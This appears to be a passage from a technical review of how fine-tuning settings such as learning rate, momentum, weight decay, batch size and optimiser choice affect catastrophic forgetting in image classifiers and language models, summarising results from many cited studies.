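The learning rate and the curvature appear in this calculation only as a product. For plain SGD, doubling the curvature therefore has the same effect on the factor as doubling the learning rate, so a sharper starting model should behave as if the learning rate were higher.

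In real networks, the curvature changes during training. Cohen and colleagues found that full-batch gradient descent tends to increase the sharpness until it reaches 2/η. In one image classifier, trained with steps too small for the sharpness to reach that limit, it rose from 6.3 to more than 2,200. At the limit, the weights begin to oscillate along the direction of greatest curvature and the loss may spike, but training usually recovers. The sharpness then hovers around 2/η while the loss continues to fall, which is called the edge of stability.

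The diagonal network behaves similarly near its own limit. Its weights bounce back and forth, which keeps the gradients large for longer. Even et al. show that this can make α_eff arbitrarily small.

Rofin and colleagues tested the role of sharpness by fine-tuning checkpoints from different points in a model's pretraining, all at the same learning rate. Computing sharpness is impractical for a model with a billion weights, so they estimated it by making tiny random changes to the weights and measuring how much the predicted probabilities moved. In a model with 14 million weights, this estimate closely followed the true sharpness. Later checkpoints were sharper, which they attribute to the pretraining schedule. During fine-tuning, these checkpoints overshot more within each step and their features drifted faster, as also happened at higher learning rates.

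However, later checkpoints have also been trained on more text, so they differ in more than sharpness. Marek and colleagues attribute the greater forgetting of heavily trained models to limited capacity: a small model that has already learned a lot of English cannot store Spanish without overwriting something. Capacity may explain part of the difference between checkpoints, but it cannot explain why two learning rates give different results from the same checkpoint.

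Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, pretrained models of 60 million weights on the same number of tokens with either AdamW or sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM first moves the weights a short distance in a direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights, which favours flat regions of the loss. They then fine-tuned both models on computer code to the same fine-tuning loss. The AdamW model's pretraining loss rose by 0.5, and the SAM model's by only 0.1. SAM models also forgot less than AdamW models that had started with the same pretraining loss, so slower pretraining alone does not explain the advantage. At a billion weights, using SAM only in a late phase of training reduced forgetting by 22% to 35% on three fine-tuning datasets, but did not help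 on a fourth, made up of text about music.

These experiments are good evidence that flatter models forget less, but the reason may not be the one Rofin and colleagues give. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss affects whether a step overshoots, while the curvature of the pretraining loss affects how much harm a given change in the weights does. Watts and colleagues explain their results by the curvature of the pretraining loss. They rewrite the second-order estimate of forgetting, ½ΔᵀHΔ, as ½‖Δ‖²κ, where Δ is the total change in the weights and κ is the curvature of the pretraining loss along Δ. They measured a lower κ in models pretrained with SAM, and they attribute the benefit to this flatness rather than to smaller changes in the weights during fine-tuning. A sharp model could therefore forget more even if its steps were no less stable.

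### The limit for Adam

The limit of 2/η on sharpness applies to gradient descent, but Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned their language models with AdamW. Doubling the loss doubles its sharpness and the size of SGD's steps, but leaves Adam's steps almost unchanged because Adam divides each gradient by its typical size. The ordinary sharpness therefore cannot determine when Adam becomes unstable.

Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, found that the relevant quantity is the preconditioned sharpness, the largest curvature after rescaling each weight by Adam's own divisor. In full-batch training it levels off at

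(2 + 2β₁)/((1 − β₁)η)

which is 38/η at the usual β₁ of 0.9. Meanwhile the ordinary sharpness usually keeps rising, because Adam adjusts its divisors to compensate. A high learning rate keeps gradient descent out of sharp regions but does not reliably do the same for Adam. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) adds that few studies have examined how these changing divisors move the preconditioned sharpness toward or away from the limit.

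Weight decay hardly affects the limit at fine-tuning learning rates. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) shows that weight decay changes 2/η in the formula to 2/η − λ. At η = 10⁻⁵, 2/η is 200,000, so subtracting a λ of 0.1 makes no practical difference.

Kalra and colleagues also devised a measure of sharpness that takes Adam's actual steps into account. They scale an update up or down until they find the smallest step that raises the loss, which takes only five or six evaluations of the loss. With this measure, they found that sharpness also rose during training in language models of up to seven billion weights. To study forgetting, they applied the idea to the pretraining loss while training the model on a mixture of mathematics and pretraining text. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were better when steps were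 large enough to leave the region around the pretrained weights where the pretraining loss stays low. Scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, were better when steps stayed within that region. Step size relative to curvature therefore matters under Adam too, although here the curvature is that of the pretraining loss along the update.

### Weight distance and forgetting

Distance from the pretrained weights did not predict forgetting in Joshi and colleagues' runs, which suggests that large steps do not do damage simply by carrying the weights further. They measured distance as the sum of the absolute changes in the weights (the ℓ₁ norm), the Euclidean length of the change (ℓ₂) and the largest change to any single weight (ℓ∞), each in absolute and relative terms. Training loss was no better at distinguishing the runs that forgot catastrophically.

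The result for weight distance is surprising because Joshi and colleagues' learning rates differed by up to a factor of 20, and Adam's steps scale with the learning rate. Part of the explanation may be that they also varied the batch size. In one pair of runs, the more destructive run had five times the learning rate but a batch four times as large, so it took a quarter as many steps. The sum of its learning rates over all steps was therefore only 1.25 times as large, and if the gradients had consistently agreed in sign, its weights would have moved only about a quarter further. This is consistent with Rofin and colleagues' account, which predicts more feature drift when a model covers a similar distance in fewer, larger steps. Joshi and colleagues measured the weights and the training loss but not the features, so their results do not test that prediction.

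Distance also doesn't account for the direction of the change, and measuring the curvature κ along that direction would not fully solve the problem. Watts and colleagues' formula predicted the rise in pretraining loss accurately at low fine-tuning learning rates but increasingly overestimated it at high ones, where a warning would be most useful. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, a measure that weighted each change by an estimate of how strongly the model's output depends on that weight (the Fisher information) explained 58% of the variance in forgetting, and the spectral norm, which doesn't include this sensitivity, explained just as much.

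Changes in the model's output may predict forgetting better than changes in its weights. In Shenfeld and colleagues' small network, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' probabilities on the new task predicted forgetting very well. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker relationship in language models. Across its models, training methods and datasets, KL divergence had a correlation of 0.52 with the drop in performance on other tasks, which corresponds to about 27% of the variance, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting.

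## Experiments on image classifiers: momentum, learning rate and decay

Researchers first studied fine-tuning settings systematically in image classifiers. Most of these experiments measured performance only on the new task, so they give indirect evidence of what a network retains. They show when old features help with the new task and when overwriting them works better.

Experiments usually started with a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into a thousand categories. Many people fine-tuned these networks with the same momentum (0.9) and weight decay (0.0001) they used for training from scratch, but lowered the learning rate, often to 0.01. Kornblith, Shlens and Le searched for the best learning rate and weight decay for 16 networks on 12 datasets in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018). But hardly anyone varied momentum until Li and colleagues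 tested all three settings together in 2020.

The experiments used ResNet-101, a convolutional network with 101 layers, fine-tuned separately on seven datasets. Five required fine distinctions between dog breeds, bird species, cars, aircraft or flowers. The other two were a set of indoor scenes and Caltech-256, a collection of images of everyday objects. The training sets had between 2,040 and 15,360 images. The hyperparameter grid covered six learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1, momentum values from 0 to 0.99 and weight decay values from 0 to 0.001. Every run lasted 300 epochs so that slow runs had time to converge, and the study took more than 10,000 GPU-hours.

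### Momentum acts through the effective learning rate

With the customary settings, the network misclassified 17.2% of the dog images. Setting momentum to zero cut this to 11.0%. On cars, the same change raised the error from 9.1% to 11.1%. Removing momentum of 0.9 divides the effective learning rate by ten. The pattern is clearest when the runs are in order of effective learning rate (all with weight decay of 0.0001, errors in per cent):

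| Effective rate | Momentum | Learning rate | Dogs | Caltech | Indoor | Birds | Cars | Aircraft | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 17.2 | 14.9 | 23.8 | 18.1 | 9.1 | 17.6 | 3.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 14.1 | 13.4 | 24.6 | 17.2 | 9.1 | 18.2 | 3.5 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 11.0 | 12.1 | 21.1 | 17.4 | 11.1 | 20.6 | 5.5 |
| 0.005 | 0 | 0.005 | 10.2 | 11.9 | 22.0 | 18.2 | 13.2 | 24.4 | 7.0 |

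Lowering the effective learning rate steadily reduced the error on the dogs and Caltech datasets and raised it on aircraft and flowers. When Li and colleagues held the effective rate fixed and tuned the other settings, momentum of 0 and 0.9 gave almost the same best results, so momentum had little effect of its own in these experiments. Weight decay also had little effect in this range. Removing it changed the error by less than two points on every dataset, and not always in the same direction.

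### Similarity between the old and new images

The best effective learning rate varied by a factor of a thousand between datasets: 0.001 for dogs, 0.005 for Caltech, 0.01 for indoor scenes, 0.05 for birds, 0.1 for flowers, 0.5 for cars and 1.0 for aircraft. Li and colleagues attribute this to how closely each dataset resembles ImageNet. Large steps only disturb pretrained weights that are already near a good solution, but small steps may not reach a solution that is far away.

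To measure similarity, Li and colleagues ran the pretraining and fine-tuning images through a pretrained network and averaged the features of each class. They calculated the earth mover's distance d, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set of class averages into the other, and defined similarity as e^(−0.01d). Dogs scored 0.862 and aircraft 0.840. Similarity only roughly matched the best learning rate, since Caltech had the highest similarity, 0.892, but its best rate was five times that of dogs. They suggest using the score to narrow the search to a range of rates, not to pick one.

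Changing the source dataset gave a stronger test because the size and difficulty of the new task stayed the same. When the network was pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, removing momentum lowered the error on birds from 14.7% to 12.3% but raised it on indoor scenes from 30.7% to 34.1%. When it was pretrained on Places-365, a collection of scenes, the effect reversed, and the error fell from 22.2% to 20.2% on indoor scenes but rose from 27.7% to 32.2% on birds. The best effective learning rate for dogs was 0.001 from ImageNet, 0.05 from iNaturalist and 0.5 from Places-365.

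The result for Stanford Dogs is probably an extreme case. The dataset's images come from ImageNet, so pretraining may have included some of the test images. Small steps would then have an added advantage, because they would preserve what the network had learned about those images.

ImageNet features did little to improve accuracy on cars and aircraft. Kornblith and colleagues found that their best network reached 92.7% accuracy on cars when trained from scratch and 93.3% when fine-tuned from ImageNet. On aircraft the figures were 88.8% and 89.0%. A large learning rate could therefore destroy many ImageNet features with almost no loss of accuracy on these tasks. Destroying them would reduce accuracy much more on dogs, where Li and colleagues' tuned networks had an error of 29.3% from scratch and 9.8% after fine-tuning. A good score on a new task at a low learning rate suggests that useful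 features survived, but at a high rate they may have been lost even if the score is good.

Later studies, even those about forgetting, still chose learning rates by the score on the new task. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) compared its method with standard fine-tuning on six image datasets and used ImageNet only for evaluation. The learning rates chosen for standard fine-tuning of a ResNet-50 ranged from 0.0005 to 0.05, which confirms that the best rate depends heavily on the dataset. But a baseline tuned this way may forget more than necessary, since a slightly lower rate might have preserved much more of the old ability for a small loss on the new task.

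### Decay toward the pretrained weights

Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, compared ordinary weight decay with L2-SP, a penalty that pulls the weights toward their pretrained values. They fine-tuned a ResNet-101 for 9,000 steps with momentum of 0.9 and chose the strength of each penalty by cross-validation on the new task. L2-SP raised accuracy from 79.6% to 84.2% on indoor scenes and from 81.4% to 85.1% on dogs. On Caltech-256, the gain was 2.0 points with 30 training images per class and 1.1 points with 60.

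They also measured forgetting directly, which was unusual. After fine-tuning, they restored the network's original output layer and tested the network on the source task without retraining.

| Fine-tuned on | Source task (accuracy before) | Points lost, weight decay | Points lost, L2-SP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | Places-365 (54.7%) | 24.1 | 5.3 |
| Dogs | ImageNet (76.7%) | 14.1 | 4.7 |
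| Caltech, 30 per class | ImageNet (76.7%) | 15.4 | 4.2 |
| Caltech, 60 per class | ImageNet (76.7%) | 16.9 | 3.6 |

In the two-weight example, L2-SP could reduce forgetting only by limiting what the network learned. Here it reduced forgetting and also improved performance on new images, probably because the training sets were small and staying near the pretrained weights limited overfitting. A variant that pulled harder on the weights that mattered most to the source task saved another 0.4 to 0.6 points on that task, but did not improve performance on the new task.

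The losses in the table may overstate how much information disappeared. The old output layer was trained on the original features, so accuracy falls if they shift, even when a retrained output layer could still use them. However, Li, Grandvalet and Davoine also compared individual units before and after fine-tuning on dogs. With L2-SP, a unit's old activity still explained around 60% of the variance in its new activity at the deepest layers. With ordinary weight decay, the share was much lower, and changes appeared even in the first layers.

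Ordinary weight decay may have caused some of this damage, depending on its strength. When the penalty is part of the loss, momentum amplifies it along with the rest of the gradient. At a learning rate of 0.01, with the schedule used in the comparison, a coefficient of 0.0001 would shrink an unused weight by about 6%, and a coefficient of 0.001 would shrink it by about 47%. The comparison therefore does not separate the benefit of pulling weights toward their pretrained values from the harm of pulling them toward zero.

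All the targets in that study were close to the source data. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with four more datasets, and gave both methods the same search over learning rates and penalty strengths:

| Error, % | Dogs | Indoor | Caltech | Birds | Cars | Flowers | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 16.8 | 23.0 | 15.0 | 22.5 | 10.1 | 5.7 | 13.0 |
| L2-SP | 13.9 | 21.8 | 14.5 | 22.3 | 9.6 | 5.3 | 13.3 |

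They conclude that L2-SP may not help when the target is unlike the source. The gains on the four added datasets are indeed small, and on aircraft L2-SP did slightly worse. But L2-SP removed about the same share of errors on cars (5%) and flowers (7%) as on indoor scenes (5%), so only dogs stand out clearly. The contrast was sharper in *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021), where L2-SP beat ordinary weight decay on Caltech but did worse on datasets chosen to differ from ImageNet. On those datasets, the best results usually came from applying L2-SP to the lower layers and ordinary decay to the upper ones, which let the upper layers specialise.

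### Weight distance and batch normalisation

L2-SP may not work by keeping the network's function close to the original. ResNets use batch normalisation, so halving the weights before a normalisation layer would produce a large L2-SP penalty without changing the output.

The scale of the weights does affect later training. After halving, any given change is twice as large relative to the weights, so the loss responds twice as strongly and the gradient doubles. The next step is then twice as long in absolute terms and four times as long relative to the weights. In general, the effective learning rate of such a layer is proportional to

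η/‖θ‖²

Weight decay shrinks ‖θ‖ during a run, which raises the effective learning rate, while L2-SP keeps ‖θ‖ roughly stable. Fine-tuning on data similar to the pretraining data works best at a low effective learning rate. Li and colleagues suggest that this could explain why L2-SP does better than ordinary weight decay on the dogs dataset, and that ordinary decay might do as well with a lower initial learning rate.

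Their evidence for this is mixed. The best learning rate was mostly lower with weight decay than with L2-SP, as expected if a lower rate had to compensate for shrinking weights. On the dogs dataset, however, the weights grew under both methods. The L2-SP penalty rose sharply in the first steps and then levelled off, so the best run did not stay especially close to its starting point. Mirzadeh and colleagues use the link between weight decay and learning rate to explain why weight decay might increase forgetting, and cite an earlier comparison in which it did.

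### Selective decay

Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, argue that the weakness of L2-SP is that it pulls on every layer all the time. A strong pull prevents the network from fitting the new data, and a weak one has little effect. Their alternative, selective projection decay, decides at each step whether to pull each layer back. For a layer with weights θ, pretrained weights θ₀ and gradient g, it calculates

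c = −gᵀ(θ − θ₀)

If c is negative, the direction that lowers the loss points back toward the pretrained weights. Momentum may still carry the layer further out. In that case the method takes the weights θ̃ that Adam's step has produced and replaces them with

θ̃ − λr(θ̃ − θ₀), where r = max(0, d_new − d_old)/d_new

Here d_old and d_new are the layer's distances from θ₀ before and after Adam's step. If the distance grew from 1.00 to 1.02, λ = 1 returns it to 1.00 and λ = 2 reduces it to 0.98. If c is positive, the layer keeps Adam's step unchanged.

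One test of selective decay used CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions and can classify many kinds of image without fine-tuning. The images came from DomainNet, which contains the same 345 categories in six styles, including photographs, clip art and sketches. After fine-tuning on photographs with AdamW, CLIP classified 84.8% of new photographs correctly and averaged 39.3% on the other styles. With L2-SP the figures were 82.3% and 37.3%, and with selective decay they were 87.1% and 45.9%.

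Selective decay also left the weights closer to their starting point, but distance alone does not explain the result. In a second experiment, Tian and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on clip art with many penalty strengths. When both methods left the weights at a distance of 0.34 from their pretrained values, accuracy on other styles averaged 41.1% with L2-SP and 45.3% with selective decay, so it must also have mattered which layers moved and in which directions.

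A test on ImageNet comes closer to measuring retention, because it includes CLIP's accuracy before fine-tuning. On ImageNet-R, which shows familiar objects as paintings, toys and sculptures, accuracy fell from 56.8% to 43.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, to 43.9% with L2-SP and to 49.1% with selective decay. Selective decay prevented a little under half of the loss. With selective decay, average accuracy over four variants of ImageNet rose from 48.6% before fine-tuning to 50.1%, but only because of gains on two of them. The larger gain was on ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles the fine-tuning images.

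Several methods from 2025 develop the same idea. *MAPS* adapts selective decay to networks that turn images and instructions into robot actions, with a separate schedule for each part of the network. In one of its examples, freezing the pretrained parts preserved the network's ability to locate a bowl in the image but impaired its judgement of depth, so some change was necessary. *LARGO* combines restrictions on the gradient with low-rank fine-tuning. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* penalises changes in what the network computes instead of changes in its weights. This avoids relying on weight distance, which is a poor guide to behaviour. The paper reports better accuracy on both new and shifted images across several versions of CLIP.

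### Networks pretrained on very large image collections

Networks with the broadest pretraining can lose the most. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, fine-tuned vision transformers separately on each of eight ImageNet variants, testing them each time on the other seven. Training ran for ten epochs using SGD with a learning rate of 0.001 and momentum of 0.9. The average accuracy of a network pretrained on two billion captioned web images fell from 61.5% to 23.4%. A network of the same design pretrained only on ImageNet gained 1.3 points, reaching 44.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet, which both networks had learned before fine-tuning, fell by 28.5 points in the first network and rose by 0.6 in the second.

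Lower learning rates reduced the damage but did not remove it. Hwang and colleagues reran the experiment at rates from 0.0005 down to 0.00005, for up to 25 epochs. By the time the web-trained network had fitted the new data, it had still lost well over the 5.5 points lost by a network pretrained on 14 million labelled images.

Changing the optimiser as well made a much larger difference. With AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00001, the web-trained network lost only 4.8 points while classifying 99.7% of the fine-tuning images correctly. At 0.001, it lost 56.1 points and did not fit the new data well. Good settings can therefore prevent most of the collapse while still letting the network fit the new task. Even with these settings, networks with web-scale pretraining lost more than those trained only on labelled images.

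*How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (2022) compared SGD with AdamW on seven networks and five tests using images that differed from the fine-tuning data. AdamW did much better on vision transformers and on ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and the gap was generally smaller on older ResNets. The gap tended to appear in networks whose first layer had unusually large gradients. SGD may do badly on these networks because it moves the layers with the largest gradients furthest, whereas Adam gives all layers steps of similar size, but the paper does not establish whether the large gradients caused the gap.

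Hwang and colleagues also varied weight decay for the web-trained network under SGD. The average loss was 38.1 points without decay, between 39 and 45 points for coefficients from 0.0001 to 0.005, 49.4 points at 0.01 and 59.3 points at 0.1. The update equations predict roughly this pattern. Over ten epochs on a dataset of 50,000 images, a coefficient of 0.0001 removes 0.4% of an unused weight, while 0.1 removes 98%. Strong decay made the collapse considerably worse, but decay at ordinary strengths was not its main cause.

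### Experiments that score the old task

Researchers in continual learning, in which a network learns a series of tasks, routinely measure forgetting. They usually use small networks without broad pretraining. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained a network on 20 successive tasks, each with five categories of small photographs. With plain SGD, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 31 points from its peak. Combining small batches, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and a high initial learning rate that declined from task to task reduced the drop to 8 points. Because they changed all these settings together, the result does not show how much each contributed.

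In a smaller experiment with two tasks, they applied the combined recipe to one task at a time. The network's forgetting of the first task was 19.4 points when they used the recipe on neither task, 12.5 when they used it only on the second, 4.8 when they used it only on the first, and 1.6 when they used it on both. How the network learned the first task therefore mattered more than how it learned the second. Marek and colleagues later found a similar pattern in small language models, which forgot least when pretrained at a high learning rate and fine-tuned at a low one. Someone who fine-tunes a released model can choose the fine-tuning settings but not how the model was pretrained.

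*Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton, 2021) compared plain SGD, SGD with momentum of 0.9, Adam, and RMSProp, which rescales gradients as Adam does but has no momentum. Small networks learned to distinguish two handwritten digits, then two others, then the first pair again. Each optimiser used the learning rate that completed the whole sequence fastest, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of momentum at a fixed effective learning rate.

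The ranking of the optimisers depended on the measure of forgetting. RMSProp kept by far the most accuracy on the first pair of digits, but plain SGD relearned that pair fastest relative to the time it had first needed. When the experiment was repeated with pictures of clothing, accuracy on the first pair fell below 0.1% with all four optimisers. Plain SGD again had the advantage in relearning, which the accuracy scores alone would not have shown.

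## Experiments on language models: learning rate and batch size

Many reports of severe forgetting in language models come from runs at learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶ or 2 × 10⁻⁵. In *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could learn new tasks at lower rates while forgetting less. They chose two tasks on which open models do badly. In MedCalc, the model reads a short patient note and does a clinical calculation, such as a stroke-risk score. The 10,100 MedCalc training examples include worked reasoning. In ESCI, the model judges how well a product matches a shopper's search, using four labels.

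From each run, Lin and colleagues kept the checkpoint that scored best on the new task. They then measured its average performance on instruction following (IFEval), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval). The results for MedCalc, in per cent, were:

| Model | MedCalc at 10⁻⁶ | MedCalc at 5 × 10⁻⁶ | General ability at 10⁻⁶ | General ability at 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 62.0 | 33.4 |
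| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 57.8 | 78.4 | 54.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9 | 55.1 | 67.3 | 26.6 |
| Average | 53.4 | 55.8 | 69.2 | 38.1 |

On average, the higher rate added 2.4 points on MedCalc and cost 31.2 points of general ability. Gemma did worse on both.

Lin and colleagues also tried five methods of limiting the damage at the higher rate, and none worked as well as lowering the rate. A penalty on distance from the starting weights raised general ability only from 38.1% to 39.5%. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones raised it to 64.4%, but MedCalc accuracy fell to 40.1%. Their own method, which gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability, reached 50.2% on general ability and 54.2% on MedCalc. LoRA scored only 26.6% on MedCalc, so the rate was probably too low for it and the comparison is weak evidence of how well LoRA preserves general ability.

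### Unlikely tokens and the size of a safe step

The mathematical argument in the same work concerns how far each step moves the model's output probabilities. Suppose fine-tuning must improve the loss on the new data by a fixed amount G, using steps of size s. Under their assumptions, the rise in loss on the old data is at most

k₁G + k₂G²s

where k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. A smaller step shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged, so the bound permits some forgetting at any learning rate. It is also only an upper limit. It shows that small steps give a better guarantee, not that large steps must do harm.

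In a second result, the largest step that keeps forgetting below a chosen tolerance is proportional to 1/√h, where h is the average number of tokens per example to which the model assigns low probability. If h is a quarter as large, the step can be twice as large. In the MedCalc data, most tokens are easy for the models to predict, and the difficult ones tend to occur in specialist details, such as a conversion factor between drug doses.

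The experiments on ESCI fit this result. A rate of 10⁻⁶ gave a better trade-off than 5 × 10⁻⁶ when the training answers included reasoning, but the two rates did about equally well when the answers contained only the label. So a rate that is safe for short answers may be too high for long ones.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the lower rate did not remove all forgetting and sometimes left a noticeable gap in performance on the new task. The gap was large when Prashant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on Galician. A small fixed rate reduced the average drop in scores on four benchmarks from 14.3 points to 0.7, but the fine-tuned model's answers beat the original model's in 77.5% of comparisons (adjusted for ties), down from 89.0% at the usual rate. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) also found that the effect of the learning rate depended on both the model and the new task,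 and it does not identify a rate that is safe for all models and tasks.

### Choosing settings by old and new abilities together

Joshi and colleagues varied batch size as well as learning rate. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B separately on multiple-choice chemistry questions (Science), on selecting software tools and filling in their inputs (ToolUse), and on American bar exam questions. They tried all 21 combinations of seven learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ and batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64. Each run lasted two epochs and used AdamW without weight decay, and they averaged results over three random seeds.

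To measure retention, they averaged scores in nine areas: programming, instruction following, truthfulness, general knowledge, common sense, working out what pronouns refer to, mathematics, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), and refusal of harmful requests.

One comparison on ToolUse measured old abilities in six of these areas, to match an earlier study. A run with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 64 scored 67.4% on the new task, and a run at 10⁻⁵ with batches of 16 scored 66.3%. The 1.03-point difference is one question on the 97-question test. Choosing by ToolUse score would have selected the first run, which averaged 9.27 points lower on the old abilities (54.3% against 63.5%, compared with 65.0% for the original model). Its instruction-following score fell from 73.3% to 40.1%, while its general knowledge score fell by just over a point.

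They therefore propose choosing the setting with the highest value of

gain on the new task − average loss on old abilities

with both terms in percentage points. On Science, the best setting under this rule gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4. Choosing by the new task alone added 2.2 points of gain and 7.1 points of loss. On ToolUse, both rules chose the same setting in the full sweep, with a gain of 28.5 points and a loss of 2.8. On the bar exam they also agreed, but the chosen setting gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9, including 19 points in mathematics and 23 in instruction following.

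The rule gives equal weight to a point on the new task and a point on the average of nine old abilities, so a nine-point drop in one ability counts as only one point. With the setting selected by this rule on Science, the instruction-following score fell by 9.0 points, but a 5.8-point gain in programming partly offset this drop in the average. Someone who cares about a particular ability would need to weight it more heavily or set a separate limit for it.

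Among settings that lost no more than 3 points on average on old abilities, the best gained 35.6 points on Science and 28.5 on ToolUse, but only 7.3 on the bar exam. Lower learning rates therefore preserved old abilities with little sacrifice of new-task gains on Science and ToolUse, but with a large sacrifice on the bar exam.

Too few updates may explain part of the difficulty with the bar exam. Its training set has 1,501 examples, so two epochs with batches of 16 allow about 188 updates, compared with 334 for Science. A low learning rate may not train the model enough in so few updates. Joshi and colleagues tested longer training on Science and found that a third epoch at a low rate helped slightly but did not match the gains at higher rates. This is a weak test because a third epoch adds only 50% more updates, while a run at a fifth of the learning rate would need about five times as many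 to compensate.

A repeat of the sweep on Qwen2.5-14B and a smaller set of runs on Llama-3.1-8B produced the same pattern. Catastrophic forgetting still occurred in the 14B model, but suitable settings avoided most of it.

### Searching with fewer runs

Testing nine abilities after every run takes a lot of compute, so Joshi and colleagues looked for a smaller set of tests. The losses in different abilities mostly rose and fell together across settings, which suggested that a few tests might be enough. On the Science task, they tried all 84 sets of three abilities and found 23 that led to the same choice of settings as the full suite. They kept one of these sets, which tests general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests. It also led to the same choice as the full suite on the other two tasks.

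Their search also reduces the number of runs. It starts with the smallest batch size and the middle of the seven learning rates, 3 × 10⁻⁵. If the average loss exceeds 2 points, it moves to the middle of the lower rates, and otherwise to the middle of the higher ones. Searching the seven rates this way takes three runs. A fourth run then tries the best rate so far with the next larger batch size.

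In a retrospective check, these four runs found the best of the 21 settings on Science and ToolUse. On the bar exam, the setting found was 2.7 points worse than the best under their rule, probably because the search excludes higher learning rates once the loss passes 2 points. The best overall setting on that exam lost almost 10.

### Batch size at a fixed number of epochs

At low learning rates, batches of 16 usually matched or beat larger batches on the new task, with no extra loss of old abilities. Above the rate at which catastrophic forgetting began, the effect of batch size varied between tasks.

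The extra noise from small batches would increase forgetting in the diagonal linear network, but it seems too weak to matter in these language models at low learning rates. However, the experiments changed the noise and the number of updates together, so the noise may have had a small harmful effect that the benefits of smaller batches outweighed.

### Learning from the model's own outputs

Some researchers attribute forgetting in SFT to the source of the training answers rather than to the settings. Training is on-policy when the model learns from outputs it generates during the run, as in reinforcement learning. SFT is off-policy because its example answers come from somewhere else.

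Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on mathematics, chemistry and tool use with Qwen2.5-3B, and on picking up objects with a robot model. They tried many settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no change in old abilities. SFT reached similar scores only with substantial forgetting, which grew rapidly as the new-task score approached its maximum.

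Their explanation is that on-policy training only adjusts the probabilities of answers the model already gives, so it tends to find a solution close to the original model. In the language models, the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' output probabilities on the new task accounted for 71% of the variance in forgetting.

When they also gave SFT in their small image network the set of correct labels that required the least change in the original probabilities, it forgot less than reinforcement learning did. SFT on answers from a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. These results suggest that on-policy training helps by supplying suitable answers, and that SFT can do as well if it has them.

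Chen and colleagues, in *Retaining by Doing*, also credited on-policy data with reducing forgetting. Joshi and colleagues repeated four of their comparisons, using the SFT learning rates from the released training script, and then ran SFT again with lower rates and smaller batches. The table gives the change in percentage points on the new task, followed by the average change on five other tasks:

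| Model and new task | SFT, script's rate | SFT, retuned | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction following | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, general knowledge | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruction following | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

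Most of the apparent disadvantage of SFT came from its settings. The script set SFT's learning rate to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the 8-billion-weight model and 10⁻⁴ for the smaller one, while reinforcement learning used 5 × 10⁻⁶. After retuning, SFT caused about as little forgetting as reinforcement learning in the 8-billion-weight model, but reinforcement learning still retained more in the smaller one. Reinforcement learning might also have improved with retuning, since Joshi and colleagues looked for better settings only for SFT.

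They made a more even comparison with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), an on-policy method that learns from example answers. The model being trained, called the student, first writes its own answer. A second copy, called the teacher, also sees the example answer, and the student learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities at each point in the student's answer. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. Joshi and colleagues searched 21 settings for SFT and 42 for SDFT. The largest gains on the new task within each limit on average loss were:

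| Largest average loss allowed | Method | Science | ToolUse | Bar exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | SFT | 34.6 | 25.1 | 7.3 |
| 2 points | SDFT | 31.2 | 27.1 | 8.6 |
| 3 points | SFT | 35.6 | 28.5 | 7.3 |
| 3 points | SDFT | 36.0 | 28.5 | 18.5 |

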